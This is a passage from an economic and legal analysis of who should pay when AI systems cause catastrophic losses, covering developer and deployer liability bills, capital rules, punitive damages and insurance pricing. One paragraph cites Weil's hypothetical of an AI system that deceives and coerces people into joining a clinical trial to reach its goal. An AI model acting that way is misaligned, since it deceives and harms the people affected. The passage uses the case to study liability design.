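Hay and Spier make customers pay first because they assume that manufacturers cannot observe or control how customers behave. That assumption fits AI poorly, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how deployers use it, impose conditions and cut off a dangerous customer. Their reasoning therefore favours making the developer pay first, though less so for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and run. They also assume that the manufacturer can always pay and faces perfect competition,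 but frontier developers meet neither condition.

Another of their results shows that making the developer pay for harm can drive away harmless customers. For example, a product might cost $10 to make. Among its customers, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer has to pay for the harm and cannot tell the two groups apart, its average liability is $3 a customer and it must charge $13. The harmless customers leave, the price rises to $310, and only the harmful customers buy the product. Almost all of its benefit to society disappears. A developer can avoid some of this problem by charging more for risky uses, but only if it can identify them.

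### Proposals that concentrate liability on developers

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute released another model bill for American states. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage in twelve months. Illinois's SB 3444 has similar thresholds, but above them a merely careless developer would escape liability.

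The bill covers every frontier developer that contributed to the model. If one frontier developer built the original model and another fine-tuned it, both would be jointly and severally liable, and each could seek contribution from the other. The bill also voids any contract clause that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer (cover its losses) for liability under the bill. The worked case might not qualify, because a court might not count misdirected payments as property damage. Victims might then have to argue that the failure disrupted critical infrastructure, such as the banking system.

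The bill exempts deployers only from the liability it creates, so victims could still sue a deployer for negligence or under existing product liability law. The institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would go further by making developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for a defective model, to the extent that their own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm (close enough to it for the law to hold them responsible). A state that passed both bills would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes but keep deployers liable for defective models in some of the same cases, so it would not channel liability to developers alone.

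Congress could block either bill. A bipartisan draft House bill released in June 2026 would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Grande, 2026, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

Trout, who later co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, proposed something closer to true channelling in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Under this proposal, which borrows from American nuclear law, developers would bear strict, exclusive and limited liability to third parties for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Developers would have to carry insurance for this liability.

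Trout argues that exclusive liability reduces litigation and the total risk that insurers face from one event. His case for capping liability is more debatable. He argues that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above its assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would improve on the present position. He thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, though he thinks it would reduce their activity. That reduction is a disadvantage only if the lost activity was worth its risks. In the worked case, a $200 billion cap would make no difference, because the total loss is $60 billion and the developer runs out of money at $20.3 billion.

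### Whether channelling would make deployers careless

If only the developer is liable, a deployer has less reason to guard against harm to strangers. The payment limit in the earlier example costs $10,000 a year and prevents $75,000 of expected harm per deployer, but a deployer with no liability would save nothing by adopting it. Such a deployer might also use the model in more dangerous ways. The developer could raise its prices to cover the damages it expects to pay, but a uniform price would not reward deployers for being careful.

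Trout cites research suggesting that operators can do less to reduce harm as models become more autonomous and as developers come to know more than operators about the risks. That seems right about finding defects, but a limit on payments works however autonomous the agent is, and becomes more valuable as autonomy increases.

Another reply is that liability for a very large loss may give a small company little reason to take precautions. The payment limit reduces the harm through each deployer from $15 million to $7.5 million. A deployer whose assets and insurance total $6 million is ruined in either case, so even full liability gives it no reason to pay for the limit. Liability for ordinary losses works better. If one deployer's own mistake could cause $4 million of harm, halving that harm would save it and its insurer $2 million. Trout's proposal and the institute's bill on catastrophic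 harm apply only to catastrophes, so deployers would still be liable for ordinary mistakes. That liability would give them a reason to adopt the payment limit, which reduces the harm from both ordinary mistakes and catastrophes.

The developer can also require care through its contracts. Once it has to pay for harm that deployers cause, it has a reason to insist on payment limits and to cut off deployers that ignore them. But monitoring thousands of businesses is expensive, and a developer competing for customers may be reluctant to cut any off.

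These replies only partly solve the problem. The hardest case for exclusive liability is a large deployer that gives a model control of something dangerous, such as a power grid, against the developer's advice. The deployer can afford to pay, it chose the use, and it may never have had the ordinary losses that would have made it careful. Keeping deployers liable for negligence, as the institute's bill does, would preserve their incentive to be careful in such cases. But insurers would again have to hold money against thousands of deployers' policies, which Trout's proposal is meant to avoid.

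### Proposals that reach both companies

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, would let victims sue a developer for carelessness in design or warnings, for breaking an express warranty, or for supplying a model in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. For the last of these, the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care". The bill covers financial injury, so it fits the worked case better than the European directive does. In late August 2026, the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk still listed it as introduced.

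A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the claim against the deployer if the developer was a party to the case and could pay. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable to the same extent and could then try to recover the money from the developer.

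That is nearly the reverse of Hay and Spier's rule. The developer pays first, and its customers owe whatever it cannot pay. This gives deployers a reason to buy from companies that can pay, and protects victims of small foreign developers. It works badly for a loss common to many deployers. If a $60 billion defect bankrupts the developer, all 4,000 deployers become liable for the rest at once, including those that used the model exactly as intended. Victims might collect up to $44.3 billion, but the deployers would go bankrupt because they chose the same popular supplier.

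The bill is unclear about how liability is divided when both companies are at fault. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary says the companies may be jointly and severally liable. The bill's text says each may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which sounds more like several liability. In the worked case, the difference could be worth $6 billion to the victims.

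The EU's product liability directive divides responsibility by what each company did to the product. It covers the manufacturer of a finished product, the manufacturer of a defective component, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. If a deployer sells an accounting product that contains a developer's model, the deployer can be liable as the manufacturer and the developer as the maker of a component. Victims can hold them jointly and severally liable. A firm that only uses an AI agent in its own office is not a manufacturer under these rules.

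| Proposal or law | Developer | Deployer | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsalidis's bill on catastrophic harm | Strictly liable for catastrophes | Liable only under other laws | Voids indemnities that protect frontier developers |
| Trout's proposal | Strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap | Not liable for catastrophes | Requires developers to carry insurance |
| AI LEAD Act | Liable for carelessness, broken warranties and defects | Liable for modification or misuse, or in place of a developer that cannot pay | Bars terms that unreasonably limit liability |
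| EU directive | Liable for a defective product or component | Liable if it makes or substantially modifies a product | Cannot reduce victims' rights |

### How contracts move the loss again

A court decides what the developer and the deployer each owe the victims. A contract between the two companies can then shift the loss from one to the other.

OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 capped what either side could owe the other at the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. The cap had exceptions, including one for indemnities. OpenAI agreed to indemnify customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, and customers agreed to indemnify OpenAI against third parties' claims related to the applications they had built. Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 had a similar twelve-month cap and disclaimed most warranties. Developers revise these terms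 often, and large customers can negotiate their own.

In the worked case, a deployer that paid $200,000 a year for the model could recover at most $200,000 from the developer under such a cap, even though its deployment led to $15 million of harm. If it had also promised to indemnify the developer, it might have to pay the developer's share as well.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model. The paper cites no specific contracts, but OpenAI's 2023 terms fit the description fairly well.

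The best argument for voiding indemnities is that they can undo a law that makes the developer pay. Suppose a defect causes $20 billion of harm, $5 million through each of 4,000 deployers, and each deployer can just afford its share. Even if the law channels the whole loss to the developer, indemnities would let it recover the money from the deployers. The developer would then pay almost nothing and have little reason to prevent the defect.

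Voiding these indemnities can reduce what victims recover from larger losses. If the $60 billion loss bankrupted the developer, its right to collect from deployers would be an asset that could help pay victims. With valid indemnities, victims might receive $44.3 billion, compared with $20.3 billion from the developer alone. The rule therefore protects deployers partly at victims' expense.

### When the legal rule stops mattering

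The economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain freely and cheaply, they will reach an efficient arrangement no matter which of them the law makes liable. It follows, according to FindLaw's entry on product liability, that if market transactions were efficient, courts would only have to enforce the contracts between buyers and sellers.

Suppose the defect harmed only deployers and cost each an expected $150,000 a year. They would pay $150,000 less for the model if they bore that loss than if the developer did. Whoever bore it, a precaution that cost $25,000 per deployer and halved the loss would leave the two companies $50,000 better off together, so they would agree to take it. That agreement requires the deployer to understand the risk and both companies to be able to pay. As the last section on ambiguity showed, they may also disagree too much about the probability to settle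 on a price.

The victims in the worked case are strangers, so they have no part in the bargain. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* makes the same point about pollution, where contracts between a polluter and many scattered potential victims may be too expensive to arrange. Someone whose payment goes astray may not even know that an AI agent handled it, let alone which developer trained the model.

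Perfect bargaining between the companies would not solve this, because they would try to reduce what they owe rather than the harm they cause. If the $60 billion loss has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, a precaution that removes the whole risk prevents $600 million of expected harm a year. It would be worthwhile at $250 million a year, but how much the companies and their insurers save depends on who is liable.

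| Who is liable | What the liable companies and their insurers would pay | Expected yearly saving | Would they take the $250 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | $20.3 billion | $203 million | No |
| Deployers alone | $24 billion | $240 million | No |
| Both, severally (70% and 30%) | $38.3 billion | $383 million | Yes |
| Both, jointly and severally | $44.3 billion | $443 million | Yes |

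In this example, the companies have enough money at stake only when both the developer and the deployers are liable. Even under joint and several liability, a precaution costing $500 million would be worthwhile for society but unprofitable for the companies, because they could not pay the remaining $15.7 billion.

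## What happens when the loss exceeds the company's assets

Making several companies liable puts more money at stake, but each of them can still lose only what it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how this limit affects how much care a company takes, which activities it chooses and how much insurance it wants to buy.

### The smaller of the loss and the assets

Let x be the yearly cost of care, p(x) the chance of a loss given that care, h the size of the loss and y the company's assets. Society does best when the company minimises

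x + p(x) × h

A strictly liable company that is neutral towards risk minimises

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

When y is smaller than h, the company stops spending on care once another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected payments, which happens at −p′(x) × y = 1. The best level of care satisfies −p′(x) × h = 1. The developer in the worked case has $20 billion of assets against a $60 billion loss, so, leaving aside its small insurance policy, it counts only a third of the harm. It will pay for a precaution only if each dollar spent prevents at least three dollars of expected harm.

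Suppose the yearly chance of the loss is 1 in 100 without any care, and spending x on care reduces it to p(x) = 0.01 × e^(−x/$100 million). Each additional $69 million or so spent on care then halves the chance.

| Developer's assets | Yearly spending on care | Remaining chance of the loss | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or less | $0 | 1 in 100 | $600 million |
| $20 billion | $69 million | 1 in 200 | $369 million |
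| $40 billion | $139 million | 1 in 400 | $289 million |
| $60 billion | $179 million | 1 in 600 | $279 million |

The poorest developers take no care, which is also one of Shavell's results. The gains from extra assets shrink quickly. Raising a developer's assets from $20 billion to $40 billion saves society about $81 million a year, but the next $20 billion saves only $9 million a year.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes due care avoids liability altogether. If the court in this example requires the ideal $179 million of care, a developer with $20 billion would still spend less, because $69 million on care plus $100 million in expected damages comes to only $169 million. A developer with more than about $22 billion would take full care. Under strict liability, a developer with about $22 billion would spend only about $79 million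 on care.

Shavell's model treats care as effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports that when care costs money, the ranking reverses and strict liability produces more care than negligence. Under strict liability, if a loss exceeds the company's assets, the money it spent on care would otherwise have gone to victims, so care effectively costs the company less. This discount is tiny for a rare catastrophe. If the chance of the loss is 1 in 200, a dollar of care effectively costs the developer 99.5 cents, so negligence still produces more care in the example above.

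The same limit weakens the demand for insurance. Shavell describes an injurer with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. If he insures in full, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses he would never have borne. In the worked case, full cover at the high estimate would cost $600 million a year before expenses, and $400 million of that would protect victims, not shareholders. With the $60 billion risk tolerance assumed earlier, shareholders would pay at most about $237 million to remove the risk to their $20 billion, so they would turn the policy down even if they agreed with the insurer about the odds.

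### What one developer owns

The $20 billion in the worked case was realistic for Anthropic at the end of 2025, when the company had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments (Business Today, *Anthropic IPO*). It was far too low by 30 June 2026, when Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and another $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the prospectus it filed that October (Mint, *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*). Only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash (Understanding AI, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026).

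The total was almost unchanged on 30 September, at $131.8 billion. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public and raised another $26 billion from business partners, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's share of the proceeds from the public offering was about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together with the September balance, these sums come to about $237 billion, before fees and whatever the company has spent since. On paper, that is almost four times what Anthropic would need to pay for the worked case.

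Anthropic is therefore unlike the invented company in the worked case, at least for now, but smaller developers are still in that company's position. A loss of $300 billion would still exceed Anthropic's cash, and it has already committed much of that money. Its filing of 10 November listed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). An earlier version of the filing estimated that arrangements without fixed dollar amounts could add $150 billion to $175 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

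Anthropic can end some of these contracts early. It can end one with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports fixed or minimum computing commitments of nearly $266 billion, not counting $321 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun.

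These promises matter to victims because unsecured creditors generally share what is left in a bankruptcy in proportion to their claims. Suppose a developer with $132 billion in cash failed while owing $60 billion to victims and $266 billion to computing suppliers. Each creditor would receive about 40 cents on the dollar, so victims would get roughly $24 billion, even though the company's cash was more than twice their loss. This example exaggerates the danger somewhat, because it leaves out the developer's other assets and because suppliers could rent the computers to someone else and would then be owed less. But a court deciding whether a company can pay would still learn little from its cash balance alone.

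A catastrophe could also hasten such a bankruptcy. Grandhi notes that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their usage. If a model had just misdirected $60 billion, they might do so all at once, while the company would still have to pay most of its computing bills.

### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

A government could refuse to let companies train or release frontier models unless they can pay for the harm those models might cause. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two ways of doing this. A minimum asset requirement means a company must own at least a stated amount, while compulsory insurance lets it make up any shortfall with cover.

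An asset requirement keeps out the companies with the fewest assets, which would take the least care and be the most tempted by projects whose dangers outweigh their benefits. It also keeps out some companies that ought to operate. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. An owner who can pay that amount should be free to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets might forbid it.

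For this reason, Shavell finds that the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. Lowering the requirement slightly below $60 billion would admit companies with nearly ideal incentives, so their bad projects would do very little damage, while their good projects would be a real gain. He also finds that an asset requirement is worthwhile only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care. In the worked case, the average gain would have to be below $600 million a year at the high estimate, or below $6 million at the low one.

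Compulsory insurance admits poorer companies that a minimum asset requirement would exclude, as long as they can pay the premium. Shavell illustrates this with an activity that has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and the rest would gain 15. Since the expected loss is 10, only the second group should take part. Requiring assets of 50 discourages the first group, because anyone with that much expects to lose at least 5, but it also excludes everyone in the second group with less than 50. Requiring insurance for the full 100, at a premium of 10, still discourages the first group but admits anyone in the second group with assets of at least 10.

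This example assumes that care makes no difference to the risk. When care does reduce the risk, the comparison depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. If it can, insurance strengthens a poor company's incentive to take care. Shavell illustrates this with a person who has $100,000 and could cause $1 million of harm. Reducing the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points saves that person $100 without insurance and $500 with $500,000 of cover.

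If the insurer cannot observe how careful a company is, insurance creates moral hazard by weakening the company's incentive to take care. Even when the loss would bankrupt the company, paying the premium leaves it with less to lose. A company with $200,000 that pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 at stake. In such cases, requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets can be the better rule.

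| | Minimum assets | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile companies it can exclude | Those that could pay for the expected harm but not the actual harm | Those that cannot raise the premium |
| Care when insurers can observe it | No change for companies that meet the rule | More care |
| Care when insurers cannot observe it | No change for companies that meet the rule | Less care |

The exclusion caused by compulsory insurance should matter less for companies than for individuals. Shavell points out that a company's gains are in money, so it may be able to borrow against them to pay the premium. For example, a start-up with $2 billion in assets might have a model that would earn $1 billion a year and carry a 1 in 100 chance of the $60 billion loss. Society is better off with the model, because its earnings exceed the expected harm of $600 million. The start-up could pay a $600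 million premium out of those earnings, but it could not meet a requirement to hold $60 billion in assets. If the model earned only $250 million, the start-up would release it if there were no rule, since its own expected loss is $20 million, but not if it had to buy the cover.

All of this depends on someone selling the cover, but Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually none above $50 billion. A law that required $60 billion of insurance would therefore in effect ban every company that couldn't cover that amount from its own assets. With fewer developers left, more deployers would depend on each one, so a failure they shared would be larger.

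Shavell adds that such requirements tend to be undesirable when the only victims are a company's own customers, who can take the danger into account when they buy. The case for applying them to AI developers therefore rests mainly on harm to people who are not their customers.

### Bonds, parents and lenders

A company could instead post a bond, which is money or a guarantee set aside for victims before the activity begins. If the developer puts $60 billion into a trust that only victims can claim, computing suppliers cannot take a share of it in a bankruptcy. But the company loses the use of the money, and a start-up could afford neither a full cash bond nor a full asset requirement. It could pay a guarantor to back the bond. A guarantor normally has the right to recover what it pays from the company, so the company has more incentive to take care than it would with insurance. That right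 is worth little once the company is bankrupt, so a guarantor would examine the company's finances closely before agreeing.

The law can also make a company's owners liable for losses the company cannot pay. Shavell (1986) explains that this reduces risk to the extent that the newly liable people have assets at stake and can control what the company does. It can be hard to meet both conditions at once. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by a company that the founders own carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no right to profits. Public shareholders have the money, but they cannot outvote the founders on those matters. Making these shareholders liable would therefore affect how careful the company is mostly through the share price, though it would still help to compensate victims.

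A parent company usually controls its subsidiary and has the money to pay for losses. Alphabet, for example, owns Google DeepMind. If only the subsidiary were liable, any large group would have an incentive to put its riskiest models in a company with few assets. Courts hold parents liable for their subsidiaries only in exceptional cases. A statute that made parents liable for harm caused by their subsidiaries' frontier models would remove that incentive with few drawbacks, so it looks like one of the more attractive remedies.

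Lenders are a harder case because making them liable can make the borrower less careful. Shavell's 2005 paper describes a model by the economist Rohan Pitchford in which lenders cannot observe the borrower's care. They charge more to cover the damages they might owe, which leaves the borrower with less to lose. This effect is small for a rare catastrophe. If a lender were liable for the $40 billion that the developer in the worked case cannot pay, it might charge an extra $400 million a year at the high estimate. The developer would then have $19.6 billion at stake instead of $20 billion, and in the earlier example it would spend about $67 million on care instead of $69 million. It would also pay for all of the expected harm, which would give it a good reason to hold back an AI model that was not worth the danger.

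Lenders who would be liable for a borrower's harm may refuse to lend, or demand so much security that other creditors are worse off. Anthropic's bonds are already rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to the newsletter thezvi, even though its lenders bear no such liability. Models that Shavell cites suggest that people made liable for someone else's harm may reduce their own capital to limit what they can lose.

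The opposite remedy is to ban liability insurance. A company that fears risk and cannot insure against it may take more care. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union barred such insurance, apparently because it worried that cover would weaken deterrence. In the worked case, a ban would achieve almost nothing because the developer has only $300 million of cover.

### What $40 billion of capital would cost

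Suppose a regulator makes the developer in the worked case hold another $40 billion in safe assets so that it can pay the whole loss. Investors want a higher return than safe assets earn. If the gap is 5 percentage points, the requirement costs $2 billion a year, compared with an expected loss of $6 million to $600 million.

So even a rule that eliminated the danger would cost more than it saved unless the chance of the loss were above 1 in 30, and this rule would not eliminate the danger. In the earlier example, raising the developer's assets from $20 billion to $60 billion improves its care enough to save society $90 million a year. If the true chance of the loss is 1 in 10,000, no extra care is worthwhile, and the added capital does not change how much care the developer takes.

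Compensation is a second benefit. The extra $40 billion would pay victims an expected $400 million a year at the high estimate and $4 million at the low one. Each dollar of expected compensation would therefore cost between $5 and $500 to guarantee. That is very poor value if the harm would be a small loss for each of 100 million people. It is easier to defend if the harm would ruin a million people, because a dollar is worth far more to someone who has lost nearly everything.

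The 5% cost is an assumption, and the conclusion is sensitive to it. Shareholders of a company with a larger safe reserve bear less risk per dollar invested, so they should accept a lower return, as many economists argue about banks. Part of the company's cost may also be extra tax, which is a gain to the government. But the cost to society would have to fall to about 0.2% a year before better care alone justified the reserve.

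If a company already holds the cash, the burden is being unable to spend it. Anthropic had more than $120 billion in September 2026, but it planned to spend most of $71 billion on computing within a year. A rule that froze $60 billion could therefore have slowed its growth considerably, which someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might consider a benefit.

### Reserves that disappear with the loss

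The calculation assumes that the $40 billion will still be worth $40 billion when victims need it, which depends on what the developer buys with it. A developer could satisfy a capital rule by raising $40 billion from shareholders even if it spent it all on data centres, but these would be hard to turn into cash for victims, and their value would probably fall if customers had just lost confidence in AI.

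Shares in other AI companies have the same defect. If a catastrophe halved their price, victims relying on a $40 billion reserve would be $20 billion short. The developer's own shares are worse, because they are worth nothing if the loss bankrupts it. A guarantee from a business partner may also weaken when it is needed. The investors in Anthropic's $26 billion private sale included AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal, and all of them have large AI businesses.

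Market value is therefore a poor measure of ability to pay. Anthropic's shares fell about 13% during their first day of trading, from $111.50 at the open to just over $97 at the close, without any catastrophe (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A company worth a trillion dollars may be able to pay for a disaster by selling new shares, as banks did to cover their losses in 2008, but only if investors believe the business will survive.

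Bank regulators have dealt with versions of these problems for decades. Basel III, an international agreement, sets minimum capital levels for banks, and several of its design choices have equivalents for AI.

| Choice | Bank rule | Possible rule for developers |
|---|---|---|
| How much | At least 4.5% of assets weighted by risk, in common equity | A share of the largest plausible loss |
| A check on the risk estimates | A minimum of 3% of total exposure, whatever the risk weights | A flat minimum, whatever the safety tests show |
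| Larger requirements for some | A surcharge for banks whose failure would damage the whole system | A surcharge for models that many deployers share |
| What happens as capital runs down | Limits on dividends and bonuses | Limits on new releases or spending |
| What does not count | The bank's own shares, and shares that banks hold in one another to inflate capital | The developer's own shares, and investments in AI companies |

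The last row would be the easiest to copy, and the first would be much harder. For banks that use their own risk models, the Basel formula aims to cover loan losses in all but one year in a thousand. Applied to the worked case, that standard would require the full $60 billion if the annual chance of the loss is 1 in 100, because the loss would be expected more often than once in a thousand years. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the standard would require nothing. Banks can estimate such probabilities from records of millions of loans, but a regulator of frontier AI would have very little evidence to go on, and its estimate could decide whether the requirement was zero or $60 billion. A flat minimum avoids this problem by ignoring the probability, but it treats safe and dangerous models alike.

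One reason for regulating banks applies poorly to AI developers. Shavell notes that economists who study bank regulation often assume that the price of government deposit insurance does not depend on a bank's risk, which would encourage risky lending. AI developers have no equivalent of deposit insurance. Shavell adds that one bank's failure might lead to others. An AI developer's failure could also spread, because thousands of deployers would lose the model they rely on.

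No government appears to have enacted a minimum capital rule for frontier AI developers by December 2026. The laws that Illinois and California passed that year focus on audits and reporting. The more concrete proposals would require insurance rather than minimum capital. Trout's would require developers to insure their liability for catastrophes, and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed compulsory cover that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. The preference for insurance is understandable given the cost of holding $40 billion in idle capital, but it only works if insurers supply the cover.

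### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is meant to avoid the limit that a developer's assets place on what it can pay. He argues that courts should make developers pay for catastrophic risk in cases where the actual harm was small, because a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe could still pay extra for a near miss. Courts usually award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would allow them without malice or recklessness if the conduct that caused the small harm also created a risk too large to insure.

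In its simplest form, the arithmetic is

punitive damages = compensation × (expected uninsurable harm ÷ expected compensable harm)

Both expected harms are measured as of the model's release. In the worked case, $40 billion of the loss exceeds the developer's assets, so at the high estimate the expected uninsurable harm is $400 million a year. Suppose the same weakness also causes two small failures a year, each of which misdirects $10 million. The expected compensable harm is then $20 million a year, and the ratio of uninsurable to compensable harm is 20. For each small failure that reached court, the developer would pay $10 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In a typical year, its punitive damages would total $400 million, which equals the expected uninsurable harm.

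Weil would award the most damages for small harms where the precautions against them would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. In one of his examples, an AI system has to recruit people for a clinical trial and, when honest methods fail, deceives and coerces them into taking part. Money can compensate the victims for their injuries. But a more capable system that treated people this way to reach its goal might do something far worse, and its developer could reduce both dangers by fixing the same fault. A chatbot that misquotes a refund policy gives little sign of such a danger.

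Victims would therefore have to prove a connection between their own injury and a disaster that never happened. Developers hold most of the relevant evidence, and experts could easily disagree about whether a payment error reveals a serious fault or a trivial one. Weil's emphasis on shared precautions narrows the dispute to what the developer could have done differently and what other harms that would have prevented, which a court can at least examine.

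Estimating the probability is a more serious difficulty. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the punitive award in the example falls from $200 million to $2 million. Weil accepts that any estimate would be rough, but answers that ignoring the risk means setting it at zero, which is certainly wrong, and that a regulator deciding how much safety to demand would have to make similar judgements. That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers regulation, but it is less convincing when the jury making the estimate has just heard from an injured victim. A developer also cannot plan around an award that might vary a hundredfold.

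The American Constitution may also limit these punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court suggested that due process would rarely allow punitive damages ten or more times the compensation. The ratio in the example is 20. If small failures happened only once in ten years, the ratio would be 400, and a $10 million injury would lead to $4 billion in punitive damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuries to people outside the case.

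Defenders of the proposal can cite an earlier case, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the court upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater harm. A state could strengthen the argument by setting out in law, in advance, how courts would calculate the damages, since the court is partly concerned with fair notice. The proposal could still fail, because near-miss damages are meant to make companies pay for expected harm, whereas the court has mostly treated punitive damages as punishment.

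The proposal also depends on small failures reaching court before a catastrophe, because otherwise the developer never pays the extra damages. Small failures give the developer a financial reason to fix their common cause, but also a similar reason to suppress the symptoms and leave the cause alone. The hidden defect in the worked case may give no warning, because it misdirects payments through all 4,000 deployers at once. Weil's approach is therefore better suited to a model that fails in small ways first than to one whose first failure affects every deployer.

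### Limited liability and the decision to release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a different remedy. In their model, developers decide whether to release algorithms whose effects on other people are highly uncertain. The paper finds that neither requiring a regulator's approval nor requiring tests is enough on its own to produce the best outcome for society. But if tests are cheap, requiring them and holding developers liable for the harm comes close, even when developers have limited liability.

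An example shows why the combination can work. Suppose one model in a hundred has a fault that will cause the $60 billion loss, and the other 99 could each cause a loss of at most $10 billion. Without a test, a developer with $20 billion gives the worst outcome only a third of its proper weight and releases too readily. If a $5 million test identifies the faulty model and the law forbids its release, the developer can pay any remaining loss in full. Its $20 billion is then enough to give it the right incentives, and nobody has to hold another $40 billion in reserve.

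The test removes the losses for which liability works worst, and liability influences decisions that a test cannot cover, such as how widely to release a model. Testing also looks very cheap compared with $2 billion a year for capital. But the result depends on tests that reveal how much harm an algorithm could do to others. If a model has a kind of fault that nobody knows how to look for, it passes with the other 99, and the developer again stands to lose only $20 billion from a $60 billion loss.

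## How insurers price, limit and exclude AI losses

A rule that makes developers buy insurance works only if insurers sell the cover. An insurer can charge more for a risk it finds hard to judge, but if the risk could hit many policyholders at once, the price soon exceeds what buyers would pay. The insurer can instead limit what the policy pays or exclude the risk.

### The parts of a premium

A premium has to cover expected claims, expenses and the cost of the capital that the insurer holds for bad years. An insurer that doubts its estimate of the probability of a loss may charge extra for that ambiguity.

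Risks that can hit many policyholders at once are expensive to insure because of the cost of capital. The EU's insurance rules, known as Solvency II, require an insurer to hold enough capital to meet its obligations over the next year with 99.5% probability, so it should fall short in only one year in 200 on average. Policyholders pay for the extra return that investors want on this capital.

Suppose one insurer sells a $1 million policy to each of the 4,000 deployers in the worked case. Assume that expenses are $2,500 a policy and that capital costs 5% a year, as in the last section.

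| Yearly cost of one policy | Independent losses, 1 in 100 | Common loss, 1 in 100 | Common loss, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10,000 | $10,000 | $100 |
| Expenses | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Cost of capital | $200 | $49,500 | $0 |
| Premium before any loading for ambiguity | $12,700 | $62,000 | $2,600 |

If the losses are independent, the insurer expects 40 claims a year and about 57 in a 1-in-200 year, so it needs only $17 million beyond its expected claims. If one defect hits every deployer, it needs nearly $4 billion. A defect with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring is too unlikely to count under the 1-in-200 rule, so the insurer can sell cheap policies without holding capital for it, but may be unable to pay claims if the defect occurs.

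An insurer that gives the two estimates equal weight gets an average chance of 1 in 198, just high enough for the rule to require the full capital. It would charge a premium of about $57,300. If it disliked ambiguity enough to plan for the worse estimate, it would charge $62,000. The loading for ambiguity is about $4,700, less than a tenth of the cost of capital.

A large insurer can hold less capital per risk, because the same capital can support unrelated risks. If it also has a 1 in 100 chance of a $4 billion hurricane loss, both losses will happen in the same year only about once in 10,000 years. Under the EU rule, roughly $4 billion is enough to cover both risks, which halves the cost of capital for each. The saving would be smaller if an AI failure also reduced the value of the insurer's investments.

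Even at the lower price, deployers have little reason to buy cover for this defect, because liability for the full $15 million would ruin them with or without a $1 million policy. Unless a law or a customer required the cover, their owners would be better off accepting an exclusion in return for a lower premium.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a similar formula for AI agents:

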